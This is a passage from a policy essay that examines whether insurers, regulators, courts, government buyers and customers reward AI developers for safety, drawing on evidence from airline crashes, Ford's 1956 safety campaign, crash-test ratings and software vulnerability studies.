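Cyber insurers also continued to avoid the largest losses. From March 2023, Lloyd's required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that severely damage a country's ability to function. A client could get a discount for stopping ordinary thieves but not for resisting such an attack.

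### What a certificate rewards

AIUC hopes to do better by combining insurance with a test. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. An outside auditor checks the evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained the first policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. The process involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

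AIUC pitches insurance as a way to discipline developers where voluntary promises have failed. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that companies are already retreating from their voluntary commitments. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) describes the company as linking the price and availability of cover directly to audit results, with better terms for safer systems.

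A certificate alone doesn't give developers a reason to exceed its standard. If the standard requires an agent to resist 95% of test attacks, an agent that resists 96% and one that resists 99.6% get the same certificate, even though attackers succeed ten times as often against the first. If buyers look only at the certificate, the second developer can drop safeguards until its agent also resists 96%, without losing sales. Any fixed standard leaves developers free to give up safety above its threshold in this way. The quarterly tests would catch an agent that fell below 95%, but not one that fell to 95.5%.

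A premium based on the detailed results would reward the second developer for its margin, and AIUC has those results because it runs the tests. Munich Re's approach shows that a fixed threshold can also reward a margin, if somebody pays each time the system misses it. If a supplier guarantees 95% accuracy, a model that averages 99% is less likely to fall short in a bad month than one that averages 96%, so the insurer expects to pay out less in claims.

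The evidence that insurers already charge less for safer AI agents consists mainly of sellers' promises. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, say insurers are still considering whether to base cover and prices on how well a client governs its AI. The most convincing evidence would be actual quotes for agents that passed the same audit with different scores. If higher-scoring agents cost less to insure, AIUC would be rewarding safety beyond the pass mark.

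The quality of the audit also matters. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the seller chooses its own auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, also chooses which agent to submit. A company could certify its most restricted product and let buyers assume that the rest are equally safe. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers paid for their own ratings.

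AIUC's founders reply that bad certificates would cost them money through claims. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports indicating that AIUC is not a licensed insurer, and that a partner such as Beazley pays the claims while AIUC keeps a commission. A partner that lost money would presumably raise its price or leave, so careless certificates would still hurt AIUC, but later and less than they would hurt an insurer that paid claims with its own money.

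### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues for using insurance on the risks that the market avoids. In it, Trout divides accidents by size and by victim. Insurance adds little when a product often harms its own customers, because they complain or leave. An insurer could make the largest difference with rare disasters that cost more than $100 million and harm strangers, because customers exert little pressure to prevent them. Trout works at AIUC, which did not fund the research.

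For that to happen, the developer's decisions must be distorted in a way that an insurer can correct. The textbook example is a company too poor to pay for the damage it might cause. Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and finds that a bill of that size could bankrupt some AI start-ups but not the largest technology companies. Trout thinks other distortions are at least as important. Developers are racing for market share, and research that prevents disasters helps rivals who did not pay for it. One company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

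The insurer must also be able to act on what it learns. An insurer competing for clients may charge too little to win them, or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety. Trout therefore prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). The policyholders would be a few large developers who pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. The insurer could also fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone.

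Trout does not expect developers to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, because a developer that expects never to pay for a catastrophe, or does not believe one will happen, has no reason to. The law would have to require the cover, limit the requirement to catastrophes, and bar each developer from using an insurer it wholly owns, since the developer would still bear the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes a developers' mutual for catastrophes, possibly alongside government support and bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe occurs.

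The most serious objection is that the insurer would not know what to charge. A mutual that covered five developers for 20 years without a catastrophe would have 100 company-years of clean records. By the rule of three, these would be consistent with any yearly risk up to about 3% per company. The insurer could not tell from these records alone whether a developer had a 2% yearly risk or a 0.02% risk, although the fair premium would be 100 times higher for the first. It would have to rely on inspections, expert judgement and the same unsettled tests of dangerous behaviour that independent evaluators use now. If it trusted a poor test, developers would work on passing that test.

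The objection applies more to exact prices than to the mandate itself. Insurers already write policies with limits in the low billions for airlines and nuclear operators, whose disasters are also rare. A mutual could inspect every member by the same method, which would let buyers compare developers in ways they now can't. It could also refuse cover after a bad inspection without calculating the risk precisely. But that would work as a fixed standard, and a developer that comfortably exceeded it could still trade away its extra safety.

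Even an accurate premium might not lead a developer to keep its safety gains. If a developer had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss, a fair annual premium would be $200 million, and halving the risk would cut it by $100 million. A developer that expected to earn more than that by releasing earlier would still do so and pay the higher premium. A premium for $20 billion of cover also leaves out any damage above that amount. Trout responds that work to prevent large but insurable disasters should also reduce the chance of worse ones, to the extent that they share causes.

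## Regulators, courts and government buyers

Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they don't understand, but governments can make developers test for it, publish the results or compensate the people they harm. Governments also buy AI themselves. Most of their rules set fixed standards, and fewer reward extra safety. In 2026, one very large government buyer penalised a developer for the limits it had put on its product.

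### What disclosure laws tell buyers

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and tell buyers how accurate the system is.

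California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only the most powerful models, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. For each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part.

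| Duty | Who sees the information | Use to a buyer comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| EU: accuracy and foreseeable risks of a high-risk system | Buyers | Good for everyday errors, once the duty applies |
| EU: abilities and limits of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | Some, though developers choose their own tests |
| EU: serious incidents | Officials | Little |
| California: safety framework and risk summaries | Everyone | Some, though developers choose their own methods |
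| California: critical safety incidents | State emergency officials | Little, since the public gets only anonymised annual summaries |

Buyers therefore get the best information about everyday errors, most of which they could have counted themselves. The information they would most like about tail risk goes to officials, or reaches the public in a form that varies by developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that comparable safety reports, like outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

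Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so an ambitious framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Even the maximum fine is small for a company like Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or about $1 million every 67 minutes. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the part most likely to help buyers, because they have more reason to trust a careful developer's claims if a careless one can't legally copy them.

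Anthropic supported such state laws, but in June its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

### A postponed deadline

The EU's main duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

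Suppose a company that sells hiring software has already spent €4 million on compliance and must spend €600,000 a year to keep up the testing and records. Its rival has spent nothing. Under the old timetable, the rival would have had to catch up or leave the market in August 2026, and the first company expected this to add €3 million a year to its profit. The 16-month delay costs it €4 million of that profit.

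The company can't recover the original €4 million, so it only has to decide whether to keep paying for upkeep, which will cost €800,000 before the new deadline. It will continue if customers pay more for tested software or if starting again in 2027 would be expensive. Otherwise it has a reason to let its safeguards lapse, and if it does, the delay will have caused it to spend a safety gain it had already made.

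After the delay, a company that has watched a rival save money by waiting will be slower to prepare for the next deadline, especially if it thinks the date may move again. But companies that waited may avoid paying for tests that the final standards don't require.

Because of the delay, suppliers of high-risk systems in the EU can keep or drop safeguards that the law will not require until December 2027. If most keep and advertise them, that would be good evidence that business buyers value documented safety.

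### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department later objected to Anthropic's bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had kept these bans while loosening its terms for national security work.

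Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of the dispute. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, but Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude created a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

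The contract was small for Anthropic, at about a twentieth of the cash the company generated in the first half of the following year. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic said Hegseth had implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic, and it argued that the law did not allow this. After receiving the formal letter, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only work done directly under the department's contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

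Anthropic still took the threat seriously enough to warn investors about it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, lists the dispute among the risks in the prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus mentions possible lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm. Lawyers put every plausible risk into a prospectus, so these warnings don't show how much Anthropic actually lost.

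The courts have split because the department relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The department can therefore go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

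On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

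This buyer did not reward its supplier's safeguards, but the dispute was over limits on use, which apply however reliable a model is. Anthropic did give reliability as one reason for the limits, saying that current models were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The ban on mass surveillance had nothing to do with errors, since a model that never made a mistake would be better at surveillance.

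The department's argument was also about dependability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. The department saw a supplier willing to restrict its model as unreliable. Business customers react similarly, though more mildly, when they complain about misuse filters. Demand for reliability can therefore discourage safeguards, particularly those that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

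The case is weaker evidence of how large buyers in general behave. An ordinary company that dislikes a supplier's terms buys elsewhere and cannot try to drive away the supplier's other customers. The California ruling also suggests that the department was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which a purely commercial buyer would have less reason to do. Still, any developer that wants defence contracts has now seen how insisting on such limits may harm it.

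Governments could instead use their purchases to encourage safety. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined includes a "procurement gate", a set of conditions that developers would have to meet before the government bought from them. This would set a fixed standard for winning a very large contract, but it depends on the same missing test methods.

### Lawsuits as a price on harm

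Liability can press developers to make their models safer when customers don't, because a victim can sue without having bought anything or compared any models. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

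How strongly lawsuits over harm encourage a developer to keep its safety gains depends on the legal rule. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares a rule that makes a company pay for all the harm it causes with one that makes it pay only if it was careless. Both give the company a reason to take care, but under the negligence rule a careful company can expand its business without paying for the extra accidents that result.

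Suppose a developer halves the chance that a chatbot harms each user, then triples the number of users. Total harm rises by 50%. If a court considers the new safeguards reasonable, the developer owes nothing under negligence, even though it has spent more than the whole safety gain. Under strict liability, the damages it owes also rise by 50%, so it has to weigh the extra users against the extra victims. Negligence therefore works like a fixed standard, while strict liability makes the developer pay for any part of a safety gain it spends.

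The attorneys general make a different argument, about what OpenAI told the public. If they win, false claims of safety will become more expensive, which would help honest developers in the same way as California's ban. But developers may also test and publish less, because their findings could be used against them in court. Lawyers discourage written reports after a data breach for the same reason. Courts can counter this by treating a failure to test as careless.

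Liability also weakens as a company runs out of money. Character.AI, an AI companion service, was once worth more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for data belonging to under-18s. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

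Liability is weakest when a company is failing, which is also when it is most tempted to cut costs. If a company worth $32 million has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its owners' expected loss is only $320,000 a year, and that is the most they would spend to remove the risk. When the company was worth over $1 billion, they would have had a reason to spend up to $10 million a year.

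A sale under section 363 of the American bankruptcy code usually lets the buyer take the assets without the seller's debts. The people who sued Character.AI may therefore recover little, while a new owner runs the same product. The bankruptcy still cost the company's investors nearly everything, and other founders will have noticed. But many start-ups fail without being sued, so the sale does not show how much the lawsuits contributed to the company's failure.

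### A suit against caution

American law can also penalise competitors for agreeing to be cautious. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within a span of nine hours on 12 September 2026. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

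A company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals, but it doesn't face an antitrust claim based on an agreement, because it has made none. Companies that agree to slow down together lose fewer customers but risk such a claim. They can generally campaign together for a new law, because American courts protect joint appeals to government, but they may not be allowed to agree among themselves to do what that law would require.

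Safety is not an automatic defence under American antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that competition generally improves safety along with price and quality. The law thus starts from something close to the market-discipline view, even where customers cannot see the danger.

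Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

At most, the suit shows that some customers are prepared to describe slower progress as a loss. It doesn't show that customers in general want speed. A few subscribers and their lawyers, who stand to gain money if they win, can bring a case that nearly all other subscribers would dislike. They also sued too soon for a slowdown to have affected them much, and developers kept releasing models rapidly through the autumn.

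The case could become more informative later, because to win damages the subscribers would have to estimate what a delay cost them. If each of ten million subscribers would have paid an extra $1 a month to get a better model three months earlier, their loss would be $30 million, which American antitrust law would triple. A court might then examine evidence of what people pay for capability. The calculation would probably still leave out any danger the subscribers avoided by waiting, and it would exclude people who hadn't subscribed.

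### Making every developer slow down

A law could solve the problem of developers having to act alone. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside each developer, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. In an earlier plan from June, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared this to the technical inspections that aircraft must pass.

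The power to block a dangerous model sets a fixed standard, so a developer with better safeguards could use them to get a more powerful model approved. A compulsory wait would make it harder to use up safety gains, because faster checks would not shorten it. If a developer cut the time needed to check a new model from 60 days to five, a rule based on proof of safety would let it start using the model on the sixth day, but a 60-day wait would still have 55 days to run. The developer could still use the gain to build a larger model.

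Amodei also claims surprisingly little in his essay about what customers do. His main example of the "market-like forces" behind the race to the top is recruitment. People who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in it. He adds that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which it would not have had to do if buyers had paid for those decisions.

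Anthropic's conduct suggests how much competition limits its restraint. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the company's voluntary wait is only 14 days, and links its shortness to pressure from investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. A rule that also binds its rivals would put such a company at far less of a disadvantage than restraining itself alone.

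David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the law to protect themselves from competition. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued the proposals would impose fixed costs that big developers can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. For example, if compliance costs $30 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in sales and half of revenue for one with $60 million.

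The objection depends on who has to comply. According to The Decoder, the June plan's obligations apply to developers of the most capable models, and a revenue threshold like California's would exempt most start-ups. But an exemption leaves a gap, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. Sacks also needs some other source of safety, and in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported his view that developers are responsible for it. That leaves the public relying on the commercial incentives in dispute.

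Criticism has also come from the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Their involvement is a more serious problem for the proposals than cost, because companies that help write the tests may choose ones their own models already pass.

A company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public. The title of Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could then sell more. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. Investors may have expected the rules to help the company or been relieved that the delay was short, and AI shares were moving sharply that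 autumn anyway. The rise at least shows that a promise to slow down doesn't have to frighten shareholders.

Congress has not yet decided any of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coolly.

If the rules did pass, they would make safety only partly a competitive advantage. Suppose one developer can meet the standard for $50 million a year and its rival needs $150 million. The first developer has a $100 million a year advantage, which gives developers a financial reason to research cheaper safeguards. But the first developer earns nothing more by being safer than the standard requires, and it loses its advantage once the rival learns the same methods.

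That last point is also a reason to doubt that safety should be a competitive asset at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote of making safety "something on which AI companies compete", while the November essay expects developers to publish their safety methods so that others can adopt them. A developer could keep its advantage only by keeping a good method secret, which would leave its rivals' customers, and everyone their models could harm, without the protection.

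## Evidence from airlines, cars and software

AI developers have only a few years of history, so nobody knows how their customers would react to a catastrophe. Airlines, carmakers and software companies have spent much longer selling products that usually work but occasionally fail badly. A plane crash makes the news within the hour, but crashes are so rare that passengers can barely compare airlines on safety. Car buyers also struggled to compare models on safety until independent crash tests let them do so. Software customers notice an outage immediately but may never learn about a security hole.

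### What a crash costs an airline

Insurers pay most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline cannot insure against passengers booking with competitors afterwards. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested whether that loss was large enough to make airlines careful. Using American data from 1960 to 1985, they compared demand for an airline after a crash with the demand expected without one. Passengers hardly reacted to crashes before the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and there were only weak signs that they reacted to later ones. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, summarises the effect as a temporary loss of 10–15% of one month's demand, or about 1% of a year's.

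Borenstein and Zimmerman also ran an event study, which compares a company's share price after news with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. A crash reduced an airline's market value by an average of $4.5 million, which is small compared with the harm. If a crash killed 100 people and society valued preventing each death at $2 million, the loss from the deaths alone would be $200 million, more than 40 times the shareholders' loss.

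Investors seem to care who was to blame for a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found a significant fall in share prices only after crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those due to pilot error. They attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to a damaged reputation. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found a larger penalty for aircraft manufacturers, which lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Expected lawsuits and regulation did not explain the whole loss. A manufacturer's customers are airlines, whose engineers can judge an aircraft much better than passengers can judge an airline. But Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, argue that share prices move after accidents because investors use airline stocks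 for short-term trading, and that these movements give airlines no direct reason to be safer.

Passengers also forget quickly, or are easily reassured. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed on take-off from Chicago, killing 273 people, and the American government grounded the model for several weeks. *After the Crash*, an analysis of market shares, found no detectable resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year later. In Taiwan, according to Savage, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months. Demand for its rivals also fell, by 5%, so even a careful airline can lose customers when a rival crashes.

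*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied accident rates at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect better managers achieving both higher profits and fewer accidents. It was clearest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. This suggests that some airlines cut back on safety when money is short, before passengers have noticed anything. However, a study of 120 Canadian airlines, cited by Savage, found that smaller ones had more accidents when their margins were higher.

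### Who made flying safe

Savage reports that mainstream airlines from the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. If passengers had produced the safety record by choosing safer airlines, some airlines would presumably have built a visible lead. The large differences are between groups of countries. From 2000 to 2007, the risk of death per flight was about one in 14 million for airlines from traditional first-world countries, one in 2 million for those from newly industrialised countries, and one in 800,000 for those from the rest of the developing world. National wealth, infrastructure and regulation fit this pattern better than competition for passengers does.

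Passengers still had some influence. In a 1978 study of 30 common risks, people dreaded commercial aviation more than handguns or motorcycles. Savage argues that passengers who cannot rank ordinary airlines can still recognise and avoid a notorious one. Their fear also gives governments a reason to regulate, and proponents of market discipline expect society to regulate powerful AI similarly. Some airline managers wanted regulation too. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Devil's Advocate* (1989) describes the president of a large airline pleading for more of it, so that his competitors would have to spend as much on safety as he did.

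Trammell's account of aviation suggests that airlines had little reason to spend their safety gains on speed, but they did spend some on lowering costs. American rules had long kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985, when engines had become much more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing up to 120 minutes, which let airlines cross the Atlantic with two engines instead of three or four. An airline first had to satisfy the FAA that its aircraft and maintenance were good enough, so the FAA decided how much of the gain the airline could spend.

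### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Savage gives several reasons why airlines with unusually good safety records don't advertise them. Passengers have no good way to check the claim, advertising safety seems unseemly, and it reminds passengers that planes crash, which may reduce demand for every airline. Airlines hint at safety instead, for example by praising their mechanics' experience.

*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) traces the taboo to the 1930s, when airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by stressing its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

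Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. The company ran a television advertisement showing a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman said he first took it for satire. Gioino accepts that warnings about catastrophic risk reassure engineers, investors and business buyers, but thinks they make the public afraid of all AI, including Anthropic's. If so, a developer could gain business customers by talking about catastrophic risk and still damage the market it sells in. It might then choose to advertise something else, as airlines did.

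### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

In the 1950s, General Motors similarly believed that any talk of crashes in car advertising took the fun out of driving and hurt sales. Ford disagreed and gave its 1956 models stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, with seat belts and a padded dashboard as options. It also raised its advertising budget by 30% to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. In January 1956, with Chevrolet pulling ahead, Ford's management ordered a return to styling and performance. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a museum note on one of the advertisements, says that the campaign did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell."

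Ronan (1979) disputes that conclusion in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6% fewer, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. About one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, and 45% ordered padding. By comparison, power steering had attracted only 4% of buyers and automatic transmission 25% in their first years. Ford underestimated demand for seat belts so badly that its suppliers ran short of buckles.

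Chevrolet's lead has other possible explanations. General Motors had restyled its cars that year, while Ford had barely changed its own. Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's claim that General Motors executives privately pressed Ford to stop the campaign. Nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign, but the market shares give little reason to think it drove buyers away.

A minority of buyers clearly would pay for safety. In Ford's own survey, 14% of purchasers gave it as their main reason for choosing the car. That was enough to influence competitors for a while. General Motors had said it would not offer seat belts, but began offering them within months of the campaign's launch. But Ford was also selling speed. The most powerful standard Ford went from 162 horsepower in 1955 to 200 in 1956, so customers got both more protection and a faster car, much like the drivers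 in Peltzman's study.

Buyers who wanted safety could not easily tell whether they were getting it. In early 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands of seat belt, and two-thirds failed, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Packards. A careless belt-maker could therefore profit from the demand that Ford's advertisements had created.

### What crash-test ratings changed

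The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American insurance associations founded in 1959, began publishing its own crash ratings in 1995. It crashes new cars into barriers and rates each as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Insurers pay when people crash, so the institute's backers gain if buyers choose safer cars.

In May 2013 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published results for small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) in a test where only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. The Subaru Forester did well and the Jeep Patriot did badly. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports interviews with managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealers. Between the week before the announcement and the week after, sales of the Forester rose 14%, from 1,243 to 1,422, while sales of the Patriot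 fell 2%, from 426 to 419. The institute's president said "Safety sells," according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*.

This evidence is weak because the institute was studying its own ratings, and the second week included the start of a holiday weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Sales of Subaru's other models also rose about 9%. The good rating seems to have helped sales more than the poor one hurt them. Only 38% of the Jeep dealers knew about the Patriot's poor result, and very few reported that customers were having second thoughts.

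Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, use a better design. The institute gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that pass a set of tests, and it changes the required results from year to year, so a car with the same test results can qualify one year and not the next. Duong and Scott used these changes to separate the effect of the award from the effect of the car's underlying safety. In Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. Some of that increase may come from carmakers and dealers promoting the award, but the carmaker earns the money either way. For a model that sells 50,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each, an 11% increase in sales adds $11 million a year in profit.

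Carmakers changed their designs as well. Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* reports that fewer than 20% of vehicles earned a good rating when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its first frontal crash test in 1995. By 2012 virtually all did. IIHS then added a harder test that simulates a crash at the car's front corner. Its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of cars rated good in that test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

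If the award's requirements never changed, carmakers would have little reason to exceed them. By raising the requirements, the institute gives carmakers a reason to keep a safety margin, since a car that exceeds this year's requirements may still qualify next year. Insurers or large buyers of AI could give developers a similar reason if they had a test they trusted.

But the carmakers improved mostly what the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety measured. In 2016 the institute repeated its driver-side test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did as well on the passenger side, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Concerned Vehicles with Good Driver-Side Crash Protection May Leave Passengers* (2016). Passengers could reasonably have assumed that a good rating for frontal crashes covered both sides of the car.

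The ratings also leave out harm to people in other cars. A heavier car protects its own occupants better, but research that Duong and Scott cite found that an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other car by up to 47%. The institute's frontal test simulates a collision between two cars of equal weight, so a heavy car gets no credit for its weight. Duong and Scott estimate that if ratings did give that credit, buyers would choose a car 7 pounds heavier for each 100-pound increase in the average car's weight. A rating that gave buyers more information about their own safety could therefore make the roads more dangerous. A business choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one that protects the business at other people's expense.

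### Software that companies fix after release

Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, measured how share prices respond to news of security holes, as earlier researchers had done for plane crashes. Across 147 announcements about 18 software companies between 1999 and 2004, a company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when the press or an official body reported a hole in its product. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $600 million. The fall was larger for severe holes and for companies that were small, in competitive markets or without a patch ready.

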